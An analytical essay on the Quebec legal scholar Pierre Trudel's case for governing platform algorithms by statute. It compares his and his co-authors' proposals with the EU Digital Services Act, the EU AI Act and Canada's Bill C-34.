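# Pierre Trudel's case for regulating algorithms by law

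## Who is Pierre Trudel, and what is the argument?

Pierre Trudel is a Canadian legal scholar and professor emeritus at the Université de Montréal. He has worked on media law since the 1980s and on internet law for more than two decades. He argues that algorithms and artificial intelligence should be governed by laws that elected legislatures make and public authorities enforce, because technology companies' own rules are not enough on their own. He is mainly concerned with online platforms such as social networks, search engines and streaming services. His argument grew out of an older question in his field about who is responsible for what the mass media present to the public.

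### Career and public roles

Trudel directed research for the federal task force on broadcasting policy from 1986 to 1988, then ran the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), the public-law research centre in the university's law faculty, from 1990 to 1995, according to *Pierre Trudel*, a biography on the site of CAN-TECH Law, a Canadian association of technology lawyers. From 2003 to 2015 he was the first holder of the L.R. Wilson Chair in information technology and e-commerce law. The Royal Society of Canada, which elected him in 2017, still lists him as a full professor, but his byline has read "professeur émérite" since at least June 2024.

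The federal government has twice asked Trudel for advice on changing the law. In 2018 it appointed him to the panel of experts that reviewed Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications statutes, and in 2022 he co-chaired an expert group on harmful online content for the Department of Canadian Heritage. Both jobs are over, although the biography on the slides of Trudel (2024), *La culture numérique*, a lecture of June 2024, still describes him as co-chair of the group. The biography at the end of Trudel (2023), *Protéger l’activité expressive et la liberté d’attention*, a lecture from the previous autumn, already describes that work in the past tense.

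Both biographies also call him a regular columnist at *Le Devoir*, the Montreal daily, so he was still writing the column as of June 2024. His books include a 2012 introduction to Quebec's 2001 statute on the legal framework for information technology. Eleven years later, the province's justice ministry had him and two colleagues study how to update the statute.

### What the algorithms do

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into a result. The most familiar algorithms on platforms rank content. Far more posts, songs and videos exist than anyone could look at, so the software scores the candidates for each user, often by how likely that user is to click or keep watching, and shows those with the highest scores first. Recommending does the same with a wider pool that includes accounts the user never chose to follow. Other algorithms make decisions such as taking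 down a post, locking an account or picking an advertisement, often with no person looking at the case. Much of this software learns its scoring from data, without a programmer writing out each rule. The Sénat du Canada, the upper house of the federal Parliament, gives personalised social media content and streaming recommendations as examples of this "machine learning" in the glossary of an interim report on AI.

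A law on algorithms has to specify which ones it means. *L'interrupteur algorithmique, une fausse bonne idée ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes an Australian plan to let people replace their recommended feed with a chronological list of posts from accounts they follow. Guillaud reports that three researchers object to the plan because there is no single algorithm to switch off, since platforms run recommendation together with content moderation, ad targeting and spam detection. A law may also have to reach well beyond social media. *LCCJTI+* (Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys, 2023), the report to the justice ministry, lists among the newer risks of digital life the spread of algorithms that replace a human decision-maker while people cannot always tell how the decision was made.

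Trudel and his co-authors give numbers for one case, music streaming in Quebec. Bagaoui-Fradette, Dieye and Trudel (2024), in *Souveraineté culturelle et géants numériques*, cite provincial statistics for 2022, when streaming services in Quebec logged 23.9 billion plays. Songs in English accounted for 85.7% of them and songs in French for 8%. Quebec performers, in any language, also had about 8%. The three authors treat this as a flagrant departure from listeners' free choice. The figures alone don't show that, because they don't separate songs the service suggested from songs listeners searched for. Many Quebecers would presumably play English-language hits without any prompting.

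### *Régulation* and *réglementation*

Trudel's argument is hard to follow without the distinction between two French words for which English mostly uses "regulation". *Réglementation* means government rules. *Régulation* is broader and covers everything that keeps an activity in order, including law, technical design and industry norms.

Wells (2025), in *Vers une gouvernance éthique de l'intelligence artificielle*, credits Trudel with a 1998 definition of *régulation* as the process that keeps a complex whole working properly, in which the state, the market and civil society each take some part. (Wells's list of references contains no text by Trudel.) Wells takes the definition of *réglementation* from the Larousse dictionary, which defines it as the body of legal and regulatory measures governing a question. Wells summarizes the difference by calling *régulation* a process and *réglementation*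 a result.

In this sense, a platform that no statute covers is still regulated, because the design of its software, its terms of use or the habits of the industry determine what its users can post, see and do. When Trudel writes on the June 2024 slides that platforms "régulent" ("regulate"), he means it literally. He wants legislatures to take part in regulating something that companies already regulate.

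Companies contribute to this regulation in two ways. The first is self-regulation, the rules that companies write and enforce for themselves, such as ethics charters, codes of conduct and terms of use. Terms of use are a contract, although a charter may not bind anyone. Trudel (2024) observes that contracts are often the main source of the rules that actually apply between people dealing with each other online, and adds that somebody has to monitor the fairness of these contracts because the parties are so unequal. He makes these points in *Lex electronica*, in an entry for a dictionary of norms that his former chair sponsors.

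The other way is through default rules, which are conditions that a platform's technical design imposes on users unless something overrides them. Trudel takes this idea largely from two American law professors of the late 1990s, Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig, who argued that engineers' choices constrain people much as legal rules do. Users can change some defaults in the settings, but only the company can change the rest. His example is the cookie, a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Engineers designed it so that a site could recognise the same visitor from one page to the next. Marketing companies then found a way to pool what visitors had told many different sites, and the cookie became an ordinary channel for exchanging personal data. Technical constraints, as Trudel points out, also reduce or even remove a person's ability to disobey, whereas a driver can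 break a legal speed limit and take the consequences.

Risk-based regulation, by contrast, is law in the ordinary sense. It requires companies to assess and reduce the dangers of their systems, with stricter duties for greater dangers. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw notes that such models are also called duty of care or due diligence models, and that they focus on systemic risks of harm. The EU AI Act, Europe's law on AI systems, is a clear example. Wells describes its scale as running from minimal risk, where companies have no specific duties, to unacceptable risk, where the system is banned.

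Trudel bases his case for this type of law on a comparison with broadcasting and the press. A newspaper or television station gathers an audience, sells that audience's attention to advertisers, and is legally responsible for what it publishes or broadcasts, so a person it defames knows whom to sue. Lawyers call this editorial responsibility. A platform also sells attention, but it does so by processing masses of data about its users, and other people supply most of the content. In the autumn 2023 lecture, Trudel concludes that editorial responsibility is a poor fit for such a business. He would require the company that profits from the data to identify and manage the risks of its processing, including the risk that it captures people's attention by unfair means.

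### The argument in outline

With those terms in hand, the argument takes five steps.

1. The algorithms and technical design of platforms already regulate what people see and do online, because they impose default rules on everyone who uses them.
2. Companies set those rules for commercial ends, above all the sale of users' attention, and the results do not always respect fundamental rights or national laws.
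3. The protection of those rights should therefore rest on law that has the authority of the state behind it, and not on the goodwill of companies.
4. That law should oblige the companies that profit from processing data to identify and manage the risks of doing so, and should empower public bodies to examine how the algorithms work.
5. States have lost full sovereignty online, but they can still make rules that create risks for companies, and they will do this better if their regulators work as a network.

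"Risk" means a danger to the public in the fourth step of this list, but in the fifth it means a danger to the company, such as a fine or a lawsuit, which makes ignoring the law expensive.

### Where the argument comes from

Trudel has not laid out all five steps in one place. They come from lectures, scholarly texts and the commissioned report, not from the newspaper column.

Trudel's autumn 2023 lecture comes closest to a full statement of his argument. It is available as slides with long notes, and its subject is what Trudel calls freedom of attention, the idea that people should be able to direct their minds where they choose without manipulation. He compares platforms to medicines. Authorities do not allow a drug onto the market until experts have examined whether it is safe and effective, and he thinks complex online systems should receive similar scrutiny.

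The appeal to state authority in the third step comes from an earlier lecture, given in April of that year. In *Les limites à l'expression de propos controversés*, Trudel (2023) says that in Canada only a rule of law may limit freedom of expression, meaning a norm that people recognise and apply under the authority of the state. This may prove less than it seems to, because the legal protection of expression in Canada is aimed mainly at governments, and a company that deletes a post is in a different position. In the autumn lecture, Trudel gives this as a reason to think that the present protection is poorly calibrated, now that so much public discussion happens on private property.

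The best sources for the first and last steps date from June 2024. The slides of *La culture numérique* contain a few compressed lines with the claims about default rules and the sovereignty that states still have. The dictionary entry covers default rules more fully, but it largely surveys other scholars, so it is a better guide to where Trudel's vocabulary comes from than to what he wants legislatures to do.

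Trudel wrote the commissioned report with Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Vermeys, so it needs more careful handling as a source for his own views. The justice ministry gave the three their mandate in March 2023, and they delivered the report on 28 November. They had planned about fifty pages and wrote more than 120. They survey trends in technology law around the world and suggest changes to the 2001 act, among them duties of care and algorithmic accountability, the obligation to explain and answer for what an automated system does. According to a notice at the front, the views are the authors' own and do not bind the ministry. It is probably impossible to separate Trudel's share from the rest. The notes to his June 2024 slides, which carry only his name, repeat a long paragraph of the report's summary almost word for word, so even his solo lectures may include joint work.

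Bagaoui-Fradette and colleagues wrote the article on cultural sovereignty, also from 2024, as a synthesis of a symposium with some thirty speakers. One of its headings calls algorithms "une régulation par défaut" (regulation by default), which is close to Trudel's own language. The speakers disagreed over whether cultural policy should mainly constrain the big platforms or try to persuade them, and the synthesis settles for a balance between the two.

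Parts of the argument date back to 2000, when Trudel argued in *Quel droit et quelle régulation dans le cyberespace ?* that networks were changing how societies define and apply their norms. By July 2012, he was contrasting editorial responsibility with a "logic of risks". A slide he presented in Brussels, from *Vers une régulation de l’audiovisuel sur internet, parallèles et différences* (Trudel, 2012), matched the first to traditional broadcasting and the second to the internet. Ten years later, he used the title of a short article, listed in his *Publications 2023*, to ask who is responsible for content that goes viral.

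Trudel's latest text on the subject is a 2025 book chapter, which shifts the argument somewhat. According to the abstract in CRDP's *Publication « Big data »* (2025), he holds that privacy law covers only the link between a piece of information and an individual, and so does little about the wealth that companies make from the data of a whole population. He proposes treating such data as a collective resource, which would give legislatures a reason to protect it. An early form of this idea appears in his June 2024 slides, where he notes that someone who gives an app access to a contact list also hands over the personal data of everyone on the list, over which that user has no rights. If that is right, individual consent is too narrow a basis for the law, and the case for public rules no longer depends only on what platforms do to speech and attention.

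## Why does Trudel think companies' own rules are not enough?

Platforms already have many rules, but Trudel objects that the companies write these rules themselves and have little accountability for the results. He also thinks that users acting alone cannot protect some things that need protection, such as a population's pooled data.

### Default rules as private regulation

Gautrais and colleagues make the claim about default rules most strongly in their report to the justice ministry, where they write that algorithms impose their own "law" and govern behaviour at least as much as statutes do. Their everyday examples include software that sets a price in real time, picks the advertisement on a page, or shows a message to some people and hides it from others. A legislature would have to publish a rule before doing any of these things.

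Users often can't find out what a platform's rules are. Trudel's 2010 article *Web 2.0 Regulation* quotes the American legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who observed that people governed by software may have no reasonable way to tell where permitted conduct ends. For the same article, Trudel tested how RateMyProfessors, a site where students grade their teachers, handled complaints. The site took five days to remove a comment that plainly broke its rules by saying a professor preferred one ethnic group. A moderator took about two weeks to approve a more ambiguous comment. Two comments are very little evidence, and neither outcome looks unreasonable. But Trudel was bothered that moderators generally decide in house, so outsiders can hardly know the basis for their decisions.

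Trudel's case against trusting companies to choose good defaults is mostly about money. In the autumn 2023 lecture, he says that platforms sell attention to advertisers, so they have little financial reason to remove content that attracts it. They can also close an account whenever they think it suits them. He concludes that free discussion can't depend on their goodwill. The point about money is plausible but incomplete. Many advertisers dislike appearing next to hateful posts, which gives platforms some reason to remove them, but Trudel doesn't discuss this.

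Companies' freedom to set their own rules comes partly from a legislature's decision. In 1996 the US Congress gave online services broad immunity for what their users post, and Trudel thinks it unlikely that sites like Facebook and YouTube would have gone online without it. CEIMIA (2025), a Montreal centre for AI expertise, credits the communications scholar Marc Raboy with the more general point that an actor's decision not to intervene is also part of *régulation*. If that is right, a legislature can't really stay out of the matter, because passing no law leaves a company's defaults in force, and nobody outside the company has to answer for them.

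### Two senses of "risk"

In 2010 Trudel wrote that states cannot claim sovereignty in cyberspace but keep "complete power to set rules that create risks" for those active there. On this view, Quebec or Canada could set such rules even for a company whose head office and servers are abroad. The claim in the June 2024 slides is a little more modest, referring only to "a capacity" to set them.

Trudel uses "risk" for both a company's legal risk and the danger a system poses to people. Here it means the legal risk. The two don't always occur together. A platform may endanger its users where no law applies, and a company may face a heavy fine for missing paperwork that hurt nobody.

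Legal risk explains why a website follows only some countries' laws, even though it is visible everywhere. Trudel gives the example of a Calgary restaurant that delivers pizza to local homes and can safely ignore the laws of Nepal. A Quebec company that sells to Americans and Europeans will pay attention to Quebec, American and European laws, because authorities in all three places could plausibly enforce them against it.

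A legislature can turn a danger to the public into a risk for the company by penalizing conduct that endangers people. The company weighs the size and likelihood of the penalty against what the conduct earns. If the conduct is no longer profitable, the company changes it and writes the same requirement into its contracts with partners whose behaviour could expose it to penalties. The danger to the public should then fall. Trudel writes that regulation should "increase the risks associated with behaviour that puts others in danger" and reduce the risks for people who act prudently.

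Whether a law deters a company depends as much on the chance of punishment as on the size of the penalty. Suppose a practice earns a company $10 million and the fine for it is $50 million. If the company puts its chance of punishment at one in ten, the expected fine is only $5 million, so it continues the practice. Trudel doesn't give figures, but he makes the same point when he warns that people will risk breaking a law they think the authorities rarely enforce. He therefore wants active surveillance and court action to back up any statute.

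Even with better enforcement, a company can reduce its legal risk without making anybody safer, for instance by deleting every post that might cause trouble or by withdrawing a service. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new federal law would have made it pay publishers. Trudel noted in 2010 that managing one kind of risk can aggravate another. Gautrais and colleagues likewise warn that companies could manage risk by arbitrarily excluding content. The law has to tie penalties closely to the danger, and the theory alone can't settle how to draft it that way.

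### Consent, settings and pooled data

Gautrais and colleagues think the law already relies too much on people to protect themselves by deciding what a company may do with their data. Someone who joins Facebook consents to its terms, and must then keep track of how the company uses their data and adjust the settings to match. The three authors point out that this leaves the risk with the user, who is often the weaker party and not always equipped to manage it.

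In the notes to the June 2024 slides, Trudel mocks users who change the default settings, or who make a show of being fed up with the connected world and immediately quit Google and Instagram. He thinks such gestures naively treat the issue as a contract between one person and a company that swears it cares about our data.

One reason to doubt that settings protect users is that people can only use them against a harm they know about. Gautrais and colleagues report that in a 2022 decision on a class action against Facebook, Quebec's Court of Appeal accepted the need to consider hidden discrimination of which the alleged victims are unaware. A person who never learns that an advertisement was hidden from her has no reason to look for a setting. Some settings also offer very little. Daniel Angus, Jean Burgess and Amanda Third, researchers whom Guillaud cites, object that Australia's proposed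 algorithm switch would leave users to choose between a problematic selection of posts and a flood of them.

Trudel's main reason is that privacy law focuses on individuals and leaves companies without meaningful supervision when they make money from the combined data of millions of people. His examples are the automated sale of advertising space and the playlists that Spotify suggests. Both depend on patterns across a large population, to which any one person contributes almost nothing. Trudel argues that the community generally has a much greater interest in this use of data than any individual does.

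Trudel mentions Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data, only in passing, as an example of the "accidents" that a framework built around individuals allows to happen and then tries to repair. The details of the case support his argument more than he shows. A few hundred thousand people installed a personality quiz, and through them its developer collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Most of those people had never seen the quiz, so they had no chance to consent to it. Facebook's own policy forbade the developer to pass the data on, but he did.

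In the April 2023 lecture, Trudel compares pooled data to radio frequencies. Nobody has a prior right to a frequency, and states that grant one can attach conditions to its use. He asks why we should assume that the value made from everyone's data is necessarily a private good. The comparison is suggestive, but states allocate frequencies because two stations can't broadcast on the same one in the same place without interfering, whereas any number of companies can use copies of the same data. So the usual reason for licensing radio doesn't apply to data. The remaining argument is that people who jointly produce something valuable should have a say in its use, which could justify anything from public audits to a tax. Trudel doesn't choose among these in the lecture.

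### Freedom of attention

Trudel also makes a democratic argument about speech. A company can remove a post without giving the justification that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms requires from a government that limits expression. The government must show that the limit answers a real need, is rationally connected to that need, restricts expression as little as possible, and does more good than harm.

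In the April 2023 lecture, Trudel warns against subordinating free expression to any norm presented as a duty to respect "ethics" or "good practices". He was talking mainly about pressure on comedians, journalists and academics to avoid offence, not about technology companies. But the warning also fits a platform's ethics charter fairly well, since no legislature debated the charter.

In the autumn lecture, Trudel focuses on listeners' freedom to receive information, which is part of freedom of expression. He thinks the danger to it has changed. When printing and broadcasting were expensive, a censor could silence people by keeping them out of print or off the air. Now speaking costs almost nothing, and listeners' attention has become scarce. Someone who wants to suppress an idea can flood a network with robot-written messages and fake commentators until hardly anyone notices the original.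 Trudel therefore holds that the law can't protect free expression effectively unless it also protects listeners' attention from manipulation.

Trudel presents this as an old concern of the law, and he is right that rules on misleading advertising have long served a similar purpose. His American precedent is weaker. He quotes a 1951 appeals court decision about radio programmes played on public transport, in which the judges wrote of passengers' "loss of freedom of attention", but he doesn't mention that the US Supreme Court reversed the decision the following year.

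It is also hard to say which ways of capturing attention are unfair. Trudel cites three French authors, Célia Zolynski, Marilou Le Roy and François Levin, on design features that exploit cognitive biases, such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and the small reward of a "like". They concede that the border between manipulation and good ergonomics is blurry and that one has to judge case by case. Trudel admits that persuading people often involves drawing their attention away from something else. He does not say when this becomes unlawful, so a judge would struggle to apply freedom of attention as a rule.

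Trudel would keep the statutes on defamation, threats and hate speech, which deal with messages, and add regulation of the processes that circulate messages, such as ranking, recommending and targeting. Laidlaw describes a case that shows why this might matter. In 2022 a British coroner investigating the suicide of a girl, Molly Russell, found that the recommender systems of Pinterest and Instagram had promoted content about self-harm, suicide and depression. Laidlaw notes that a law concerned only with illegal expression would have required no diligence from the platforms. The danger came from supplying such material to a child, even if every post was lawful.

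Trudel's comparison with medicines is part of this argument, and others have since applied it to AI. In PolCommTech's *Saison 8 Épisode 2 : L'environnement de l'information, la philosophie et l'IA* (2026), a Canadian podcast episode, the University of Ottawa philosopher Étienne Brown calls for AI products to undergo a similar safety evaluation before they go on the market.

### Would state rules invite censorship?

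One objection to regulating algorithms by law is that a public authority that can tell platforms how to circulate messages may also be able to decide what people read. *Regulating online speech isn't the state's job*, a 2021 article in the magazine of the IRPP, a Montreal think tank, puts this objection bluntly in its title. It responded to a report by the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, which had proposed regulating online speech on social media.

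Trudel concedes in the April 2023 lecture that there is always some degree of censorship, but says what matters is that open deliberation and a judge can check it. Platforms already remove posts every day without either. He also says a law against falsehoods would need convincing proof of the danger and a proportionate remedy, and would have to distinguish an intent to deceive from a joke. When in doubt, he would favour the freedom to publish. He agrees with the Supreme Court of Canada's 2021 statement that a democratic society has no place for a right not to be offended.

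In their joint report, Gautrais and colleagues apply the same thinking to platforms. They don't want to make platforms responsible in advance for everything users say, because this would turn the platforms into "mega-censors". Instead, they want an independent judge to hear both sides before a post is removed, unless it is obviously illegal, as some child sexual abuse material is. Because they recognize that this process is now too slow, and that victims may wait months or years to have intimate images removed, they call for judges who can hear such cases quickly online.

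This answer seems to me largely convincing for messages, since a judge who applies a published law is a better censor than a moderator who applies a company's internal rules. It is less convincing for processes. Nobody would bring the posts that Molly Russell saw before a judge one by one, because the complaint is about how often software recommended them. A regulator who orders a platform to recommend less of some lawful material changes what the public reads, though no court has found fault with any particular post. Judges could review such an order under the Charter test, and an order about a design feature such as autoplay would be less worrying than one about a topic. But Trudel doesn't draw that distinction in the lectures, and the objection is strongest against regulating processes, which is the most original part of his proposal.

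### Do voluntary codes adapt faster?

The second objection is that companies can rewrite a code of conduct in weeks, while a statute takes years and may be out of date when it arrives. Recent Canadian history lends this some support. The federal government introduced an AI bill in 2022, and it died when Parliament dissolved in 2025, according to *Trouver le juste équilibre*, a briefing from the Canadian law firm Osler. While the bill was pending, at the end of September 2023, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne called for a voluntary code. The delay doesn't persuade everybody that codes are the answer. That same month, IRPP published a group of essays on AI, including one whose title states that waiting to regulate is riskier than acting too fast.

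Trudel has never opposed codes as such. In 2010 he called self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and public bodies work out rules together, "crucial relays" for the law because they update general legal requirements and apply them to particular cases. His example was a set of principles on copyright in user-posted videos, which large media and internet companies announced in October 2007. The companies could agree on the details fairly easily because copyright law already existed and any of them could sue. Without a statute, a code has no legal requirements to update or apply.

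Another part of the reply, found in the joint report, is to write statutes in general terms so that they age slowly. Quebec's 2001 technology act, for example, regulates any document that records a personal characteristic, rather than naming particular biometric devices. Gautrais and colleagues think it can therefore apply to the "smart" cameras that some businesses want to use against shoplifters in pharmacies, which its drafters are unlikely to have foreseen. They also doubt the legitimacy of relying too readily on "soft law", the guidelines and technical standards that fill in a statute's details, and note the criticism that participatory rule-making lets states avoid the work of making rules.

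Their own evidence shows the limits of this reply, because a flexible statute adapts quickly only if the government uses its power to update it. The 2001 act also let the government keep it current through decrees and regulations, but the authors report that very little came of this in twenty years.

Trudel's case rests on companies' incentives. None of his three lectures gives figures on how often companies keep their voluntary commitments, and a good record would weaken his case considerably. A witness also told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that AI developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do. Even a well-meaning company may therefore break a promise about its model's behaviour. A statute wouldn't make the model more predictable, but it could give the people harmed someone to sue.

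## What would the law require of companies, and how does that compare with Europe?

In the joint report, Gautrais and colleagues make seven proposals about the responsibility of intermediaries, the companies that host, find or transmit what other people post. These proposals are the most detailed version of the duties Trudel wants in law, though they would need more work to become a draft statute. Gautrais and colleagues borrow openly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

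### Why intermediaries are not publishers

Like Trudel in his lectures, the three authors don't think the law can treat an intermediary as a publisher, because the company neither intends nor is able to make editorial decisions for its users. Article 19.17 of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement also forbids governments to treat an online service as the source of its users' content when deciding who is liable for harm. But the company profits from its users' data and is well placed to notice and reduce dangers, so the authors would require it to take precautions in return.

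The point about editorial decisions applies better to hosting than to recommending. In explaining Quebec's 2001 technology act, the same authors define control over a document as the power to choose what circulates, decide to circulate it, and decide who receives it. Recommendation software does at least the last of these. The authors would keep article 22 of the act, which makes a host liable once it knows of illegal activity, and clarify what counts as knowing. They would also add an article 22.1 with heavier duties for platforms that control their users' data, especially the largest.

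### What each proposal would require

The proposal to apply the law consistently would mostly create work for public authorities. A site that sells medicines comes under the law on pharmacists, just as a shop does. Companies would have no new duties and would presumably face the penalties of whichever law they broke. But a host only becomes liable once it knows about a problem, and the authors don't want to wait for complaints that may never come. They want regulators to have the tools to look for illegal activity themselves, with help from groups such as consumer associations.

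Regulators would also have to cooperate with each other. The authors would leave self-driving cars to transport law and advertising to the consumer protection authorities, and have these bodies work as a network that includes civil society groups. They also want the network to extend to Europe. If Quebec adopts duties similar to Europe's, they argue, its regulators can work with their European counterparts and benefit from their measures. That seems sensible for a small jurisdiction, and a company that has already written a risk assessment for the EU would find it hard to claim that it can't write one for Quebec.

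To protect freedom of attention, companies would have to detect and eliminate unfair practices and fraudulent uses of their systems. The authors present this as linking the other duties and attach no disclosure rule or penalty to it.

A company's duty of care would grow with the danger of its service and with its ability to act. A platform that is aimed at children or carries adult content would have a greater duty than an ordinary one. The heaviest obligations would fall on platforms that carry child sexual exploitation, intimate images shared without consent, or live broadcasts of illegal acts.

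The most detailed requirements cover how a company assesses and manages risk under a regulator's oversight. The company would first identify the dangers of its service and choose precautions. It would then keep checking whether its assessment was right, and send the regulator both the assessment and follow-up reports. The regulator would approve the precautions or order more. The public could read and comment on the assessments, and a significant change in what happens on the platform could trigger a revision.

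Algorithmic accountability would let outsiders check those assessments. Someone independent would have to verify the company's technical processes, starting with its algorithms. The authors also want people to be able to find out the basis and assumptions behind an algorithm's decisions. They acknowledge that several scholars consider transparency unrealistic for algorithms, and describe an alternative modelled on the approval of medicines, in which companies share information about how their tools work and public authorities can require tests.

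None of the seven proposals includes a fine. If a company's precautions fall short, the regulator can order more, but the authors don't say what happens if the company ignores the order. This is a serious gap, because Trudel thinks states govern the internet by creating risks for companies. Elsewhere in the report, the authors describe how fines of several per cent of a company's worldwide revenue have spread. They add in a footnote that Europe, with more than 400 million consumers, can probably impose such fines on multinationals, but that a Quebec or Canadian authority might find this much harder.

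### An illustration: a teenager's video feed

In an invented case, a 14-year-old in Laval watches a few videos about loneliness. The service ranks videos by how long each user is likely to watch, and she lingers on one about self-harm. Within a week, much of her feed is about self-harm, though no single video tells her to hurt herself.

Suppose only the company's own rules apply. Its terms of use forbid promoting self-harm, but moderators judge videos one at a time, and each of these videos passes. She can reset her feed with a button, but only if she knows about it and wants to use it. The company's engineers could find the pattern in their data, but nobody outside the company can make them look for it. If a fix would reduce viewing time, the company can decide against it without telling anyone.

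Because the company recommends videos to minors based on viewing time, the proposed duties would require it to look for this danger without waiting for her to complain. It might limit how many videos on the subject appear in a row and turn off autoplay for younger users. The regulator would receive the follow-up data, psychologists could comment on the published assessment, and independent testers could open dummy accounts to check whether the limit works. If it didn't, the regulator could order stronger measures.

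The company might still hide every video on the subject to be safe, including those that help people recover, which is the kind of arbitrary exclusion the authors warn against. The process would also give the girl's family no compensation, so they would still have to sue for it.

### The Digital Services Act

Gautrais and colleagues call the EU's Digital Services Act the most advanced law of its kind in the Western world. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Article 33). Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors, mental health, elections and fundamental rights (Article 34). They must reduce those risks, for example by changing their recommender systems (Article 35), and pay for an independent audit (Article 37). Regulators and approved researchers can obtain data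 from them (Article 40). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover (Article 74).

The DSA would give the teenager some additional rights. The authors mention that platforms must tell people why they recommend particular content (Article 27), and that users of the largest platforms can refuse recommendations based on profiling (Article 38). They also welcome the ban on using profiles to target advertisements at children (Article 28). But the authors propose giving the public a formal chance to comment on risk assessments, which the DSA does not do.

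The authors cite two economists, Jean Cattan and Joëlle Toledano, who doubted that the Commission had the capacity to impose such rules on the technology giants. Enforcement so far has been slow but has produced some results. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. By August, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms. It fined X €120 million for using misleading "verified" badges, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers.

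None of those three faults concerned recommendations. The Commission came closer to Trudel's main worry in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It had opened that investigation two years earlier.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to risk. At the highest level, Article 5 bans a few uses, such as systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 6 and the annexes identify high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components of some products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight (Articles 9 to 15). Article 50 requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to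 disclose that they are AI. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for most other breaches (Article 99).

Platform recommendations are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the largest social networks' recommendations, but the final text left them out, so the DSA is the closer model for what Trudel wants. Article 5 of the AI Act might still apply to an extreme version of the teenager's case.

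Gautrais and colleagues worked from drafts of the AI Act. They seem to approve of how it bases duties on risk, but they prefer statutes written in general terms and so are wary of a law for a single technology. They would rather let existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors and make special rules only for particular problems.

Companies also have more time to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the act lists directly, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It is therefore too early to cite the AI Act as proof that such duties work.

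### Ottawa's attempts: Bills C-63 and C-34

Trudel took a more direct part in the federal debate in 2022, when he and Emily Laidlaw co-chaired an expert group. It had twelve members and a mandate that included protecting free expression and privacy, according to the Government of Canada (2022). In 2021 the government had proposed making platforms remove five kinds of content within 24 hours of a complaint. The experts generally preferred a duty to act responsibly, which would require a service to assess and reduce the risks of its own systems, but they disagreed about private messages. Participants in consultations on their advice later in 2022 broadly agreed that the government should act, and most wanted strong enforcement, according to a Government of Canada summary.

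The Government of Canada (2026) later acknowledged that the advice led to Bill C-63, the proposed Online Harms Act. Introduced in February 2024, the bill combined duties for social media companies with changes to the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, according to its long title, given in *Projet de loi C-63* (Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues, 2024). It lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. The government reconvened the expert group in March 2026, and its list of eleven members includes Laidlaw but not Trudel.

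Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed on 10 June. The Government of Canada's official summary lists seven kinds of harmful content, including content that induces a child to self-harm. Social media companies would have to reduce users' exposure to all seven, build in protections for children and publish digital safety plans. A new Digital Safety Commission would assess the plans and enforce the law.

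According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), companies would have 24 hours to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, which keeps the old deadline for the two clearest cases. The bill exempts private messages. It goes well beyond the joint report in regulating chatbots. They would have to interrupt a conversation when a user talks of suicide and direct that person to a crisis service with human staff. Members of the reconvened group, including Taylor Owen of McGill University, had wanted the bill to cover chatbots, rdnewsnow reported in April.

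| | Joint report (2023) | DSA | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Platforms that control users' data, especially the largest | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users | Social media, chatbots and some other online services |
| Dangers covered | Open-ended, including manipulation of attention | Systemic risks, including risks to rights and elections | Seven kinds of content, plus harmful chatbot behaviour |
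| Outside check | Regulator approves precautions; independent verification of algorithms | Annual audit by a private firm; Commission investigations | Commission assesses plans and audits compliance |
| Access to data | Information for public authorities | Regulators and approved researchers | Commission and accredited researchers |
| Maximum fine | None proposed | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater; 5% or $20 million for offences |

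C-34 might not help the teenager in the illustration. No single video in her feed induces her to harm herself, although the feed as a whole might. Much depends on design rules that the cabinet would write later. Geist (2026) complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to such regulations. Laidlaw has asked for an amendment requiring safety plans to expressly address "addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards". The amendment would bring the bill much closer to the joint report because it names the processes that circulate content.

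The bill's most disputed feature is the government's plan to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with exemptions for services whose safeguards satisfy the Commission. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in Droit-inc's *L'interdiction des médias sociaux aux jeunes est-elle constitutionnelle?* (2026), doubts that a ban would survive a constitutional challenge, since opponents could point to milder options such as time limits and parental consent. In *The Wrong Ban*, Geist (2026) points out that a parliamentary committee had recommended banning targeted advertising to children but not banning them from social media, and that the government did the opposite. On Trudel's diagnosis, the committee had the better idea, because advertising gives companies a reason to capture children's attention. An age limit alone would leave the ranking software unchanged for users 16 and over. The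 exemption might do more, because a company could keep its younger users by making its service safer.

C-34 was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on 5 December 2026. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on the blog MediaPolicy.ca, reports that one day of public testimony remained and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, will decide which amendments matter. Miller is considering extending the bill to video game platforms, according to *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026).

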